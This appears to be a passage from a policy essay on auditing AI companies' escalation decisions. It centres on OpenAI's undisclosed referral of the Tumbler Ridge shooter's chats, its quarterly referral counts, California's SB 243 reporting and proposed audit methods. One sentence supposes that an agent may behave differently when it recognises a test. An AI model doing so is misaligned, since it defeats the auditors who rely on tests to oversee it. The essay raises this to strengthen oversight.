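The letter supports the first explanation, since OpenAI says a different rule would have led to a different decision. But this explanation is also the least embarrassing for OpenAI, because a company looks better if it followed a bad rule than if it broke its own.

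There is good evidence for the second as well. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Mother Jones adds that she had been hospitalized involuntarily and had started a fire in 2023. If officers had received the June chats, they could have considered them alongside this history. They might still have failed to prevent the attack, since they had already missed several chances to intervene and the guns they removed were not the ones she used. That uncertainty matters for deciding who is to blame, but an auditor can judge the referral decision without resolving it.

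The third explanation is central to the lawsuits against OpenAI. In September, people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints, which Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. If so, the stated reason was also unfaithful, and the company would need to change who decides. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies the allegation, saying that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. No court has yet tested either account.

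Some of the evidence will soon be public. A federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, apart from some conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should help readers judge how imminent the threat looked, though knowing what happened will make it hard to judge fairly. They are unlikely to show who made the decision or why. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, but OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

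On the public evidence, the threshold was probably too strict, but the disagreement among the staff is a reason not to rule out the third explanation. Several people who had read the chats thought the police should know. They may have believed that the case met the threshold, or that it should be reported even if it didn't. A good record would show which of these objections each person had.

To judge how much weight the employees' dissent deserved, an auditor also needs to know how often employees urged a referral, which OpenAI could count but outsiders can't. If they urged it in 500 cases that year and only one led to an attack, their alarm was a weak predictor, but if they urged it in only three, it was a strong one and the leaders should have given it much more weight.

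O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If the looser criteria were among them, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and found this one in time to report it.

### What companies now count

OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how many conversations they came from or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

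Without those figures, a count of 200 referrals tells us almost nothing about the quality of the decisions. The reviewers might have referred 180 dangerous people and 20 harmless ones, or the reverse. They might have investigated 250 cases closely and referred most of them, or investigated 20,000 and referred 1%. A rise to 400 next quarter could come from more threats, a lower threshold for referral or more users.

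OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals help. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral apparently came before the third quarter and isn't one of the 200.

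The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that was a serious omission, because the meaning of "Yes, that's the plan" depends on whether ChatGPT had asked about a real attack or a story.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. OpenAI already publishes some exact counts on its *Trust & transparency* page, which lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data.

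California will require a different count under SB 243, a law enacted in October 2025 that covers "companion chatbots". LegiScan's *Bill Text* says that from 1 July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should cover 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says that operators must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, and that the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the reports on its website.

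This count has the same weakness as OpenAI's. Suppose two operators each report 10,000 notifications. The first had 10,000 conversations with suicidal users and showed a crisis number in 9,000 of them. The second had 100,000 such conversations and showed a crisis number in 5,000 of them. Their other notifications went to people who didn't need them. The first operator reached 90% of its suicidal users and the second reached 5%, but their reports would look identical.

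The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, which could supply the missing denominator. But it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as the Daily Journal notes, so two operators' measurements might not be comparable. The bill's July 2025 version would also have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An auditor who read a few hundred conversations from each operator could have told the two apart within days.

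### Auditing each kind of escalation

A random sample of conversations is enough to audit crisis messages, much as it is for refusals. Reviewers can usually tell from the conversation whether a user needed help, and a needless message does little harm. They should still count needless messages, because users may learn to ignore a message that appears whenever they sound sad.

An auditor can test whether an agent asks its supervisor when it should by building a set of tasks for it. In half of them, the agent should stop and ask, and in the other half, it has all the information it needs. Because she built the tasks, she knows which are which. She should also check some of the agent's real work, in case it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

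Police referrals need closer attention.

**Auditors should review every referral.** At OpenAI's current pace, having two reviewers each spend an hour on every case would take about 400 hours a quarter in total, or roughly one full-time job. The reviewers should check whether the conversations supported the recorded reason, whether a less drastic step would have been enough, and whether the police received both sides of the conversation.

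**Audits should sample the cases that nearly led to a referral.** The most informative are those that reached the final investigation but went no further. Most conversations that the first reviewers dismissed were presumably harmless, so a small sample of those will contain few errors, even if there are many among all the dismissed conversations.

**Record dissent.** Each reviewer should write down a recommendation before hearing anyone else's, and the log should name whoever made the final decision. Suppose 2,000 cases in a quarter reached the final investigation without a referral, and at least one reviewer dissented in 100 of them. An auditor reads all 100 and finds 15 that the company should have reported. She also reads 300 of the other 1,900 and finds 3. Her estimate of the missed referrals is

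15 + 1,900 × (3 / 300) = 34

with a plausible range of about 19 to 70. She has also learned that the error rate was 15% when reviewers disagreed and 1% when they didn't. The company would then have good grounds for requiring a second decision whenever somebody dissents.

Recording dissent will lead some employees to recommend a referral just to protect themselves, because they know that lawyers may one day read their notes. The auditor should therefore check whether a reviewer's dissents identify real errors, and the company should not treat the number of dissents as a measure of diligence.

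To learn the outcomes of its referrals, the company can send the police a short form with each one, asking whether officers already knew the person, whether they found a weapon or a plan, and whether anyone got hurt during the visit. Many forces won't reply, and a missing answer is not evidence of a false alarm. After any public attack, the company should also search for the attacker among all the accounts it has flagged, including those that reviewers dismissed. Each match is a case to study, and the total is a lower bound on the number of attackers the company knew about but didn't report.

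A randomised experiment, like the random draw among veterans' appeals, would give better evidence about whether referrals prevent violence. But it would be wrong for a company to decide at random whether to refer a credible threat. Borderline cases so rarely lead to attacks that comparing 1,000 referred users with 1,000 unreferred ones would probably find no attacks in either group. It might be acceptable to randomise where borderline cases go, for instance to the police or to a threat assessment team, and compare how the people involved fare.

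**A company should re-run old cases when its reporting threshold changes.** If it loosens its criteria, it should apply the new ones to cases it recently declined to report. An AI model could screen these cases first, and people could read the ones it selects. Information goes out of date, so reviewers should look for recent activity before they call the police about something a user wrote nine months ago. If the company tightens its criteria, applying the new ones to cases it did report shows which people it would no longer have reported.

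### Who should set the threshold

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). OpenAI's incentives are a problem, but they don't all push it in the same direction.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) argues that competition discourages companies from making chatbots that refuse too much, because frustrated users leave, but that no comparable force pushes companies towards safety. The incentives for police referrals are harder to predict. Reporting people takes staff time and upsets users, so companies once had a reason to report few people. Since Tumbler Ridge, a missed referral can bring dozens of lawsuits, while someone reported by mistake may never know whom to blame. A company that considers only its own legal risk could easily start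 to report too many people.

An independent body could set the threshold and audit how companies apply it. Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission and bring consumer chatbots within its scope. A public threshold would at least let an auditor distinguish a company that misapplied the rule from one that chose a bad rule. But a careful planner might also learn from it what not to type, so the commission would probably have to keep some detailed indicators confidential.

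### The privacy costs

Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. They had some reason to be angry, because in the example with 100 million users, reviewers read the private conversations of 100,000 harmless people to find 99 planners.

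The audit adds little to this intrusion. The auditor reads 600 conversations a quarter (200 referrals, 100 disputed cases and 300 others), and an employee has already read nearly all of them. The intrusion comes mainly from the detector and its error rate, so an auditor who persuades the company to remove a useless trigger may protect far more privacy than her reading takes away.

Keeping records for later re-runs is a greater concern, because stored conversations can leak and a court can demand them. But a company can't re-examine a case it has deleted. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments for keeping the logs sealed and found that the company had not shown that the federal law on stored communications applies to ChatGPT. It seems reasonable to keep a case for a year or two if it reached the final investigation, and to delete it much sooner if the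 first reviewers dismissed it.

An auditor should state what share of users the detector doesn't cover. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's contracts with businesses, which cover more than nine million users, mostly prevent the company from seeing those users' conversations. The restriction protects trade secrets and employees' privacy, but it also means that OpenAI may not notice someone planning violence on a work account.

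Monitoring could also drive away the people it is supposed to find. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a visit from the police may switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where nobody will flag him or offer him help. A ban can have a similar effect. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that banning Van Rootselaar looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, "and have the person go use some alternative chatbot".

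A false referral can do lasting harm even if officers are polite, because the person's name may stay in a police file. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but a user can't appeal a referral if she doesn't know about it. Once the police confirm that there is no danger and no investigation to protect, the company should tell her what it reported and why. She could then ask the police to correct their file, and the auditor would hear from some of the people the company had reported by mistake.
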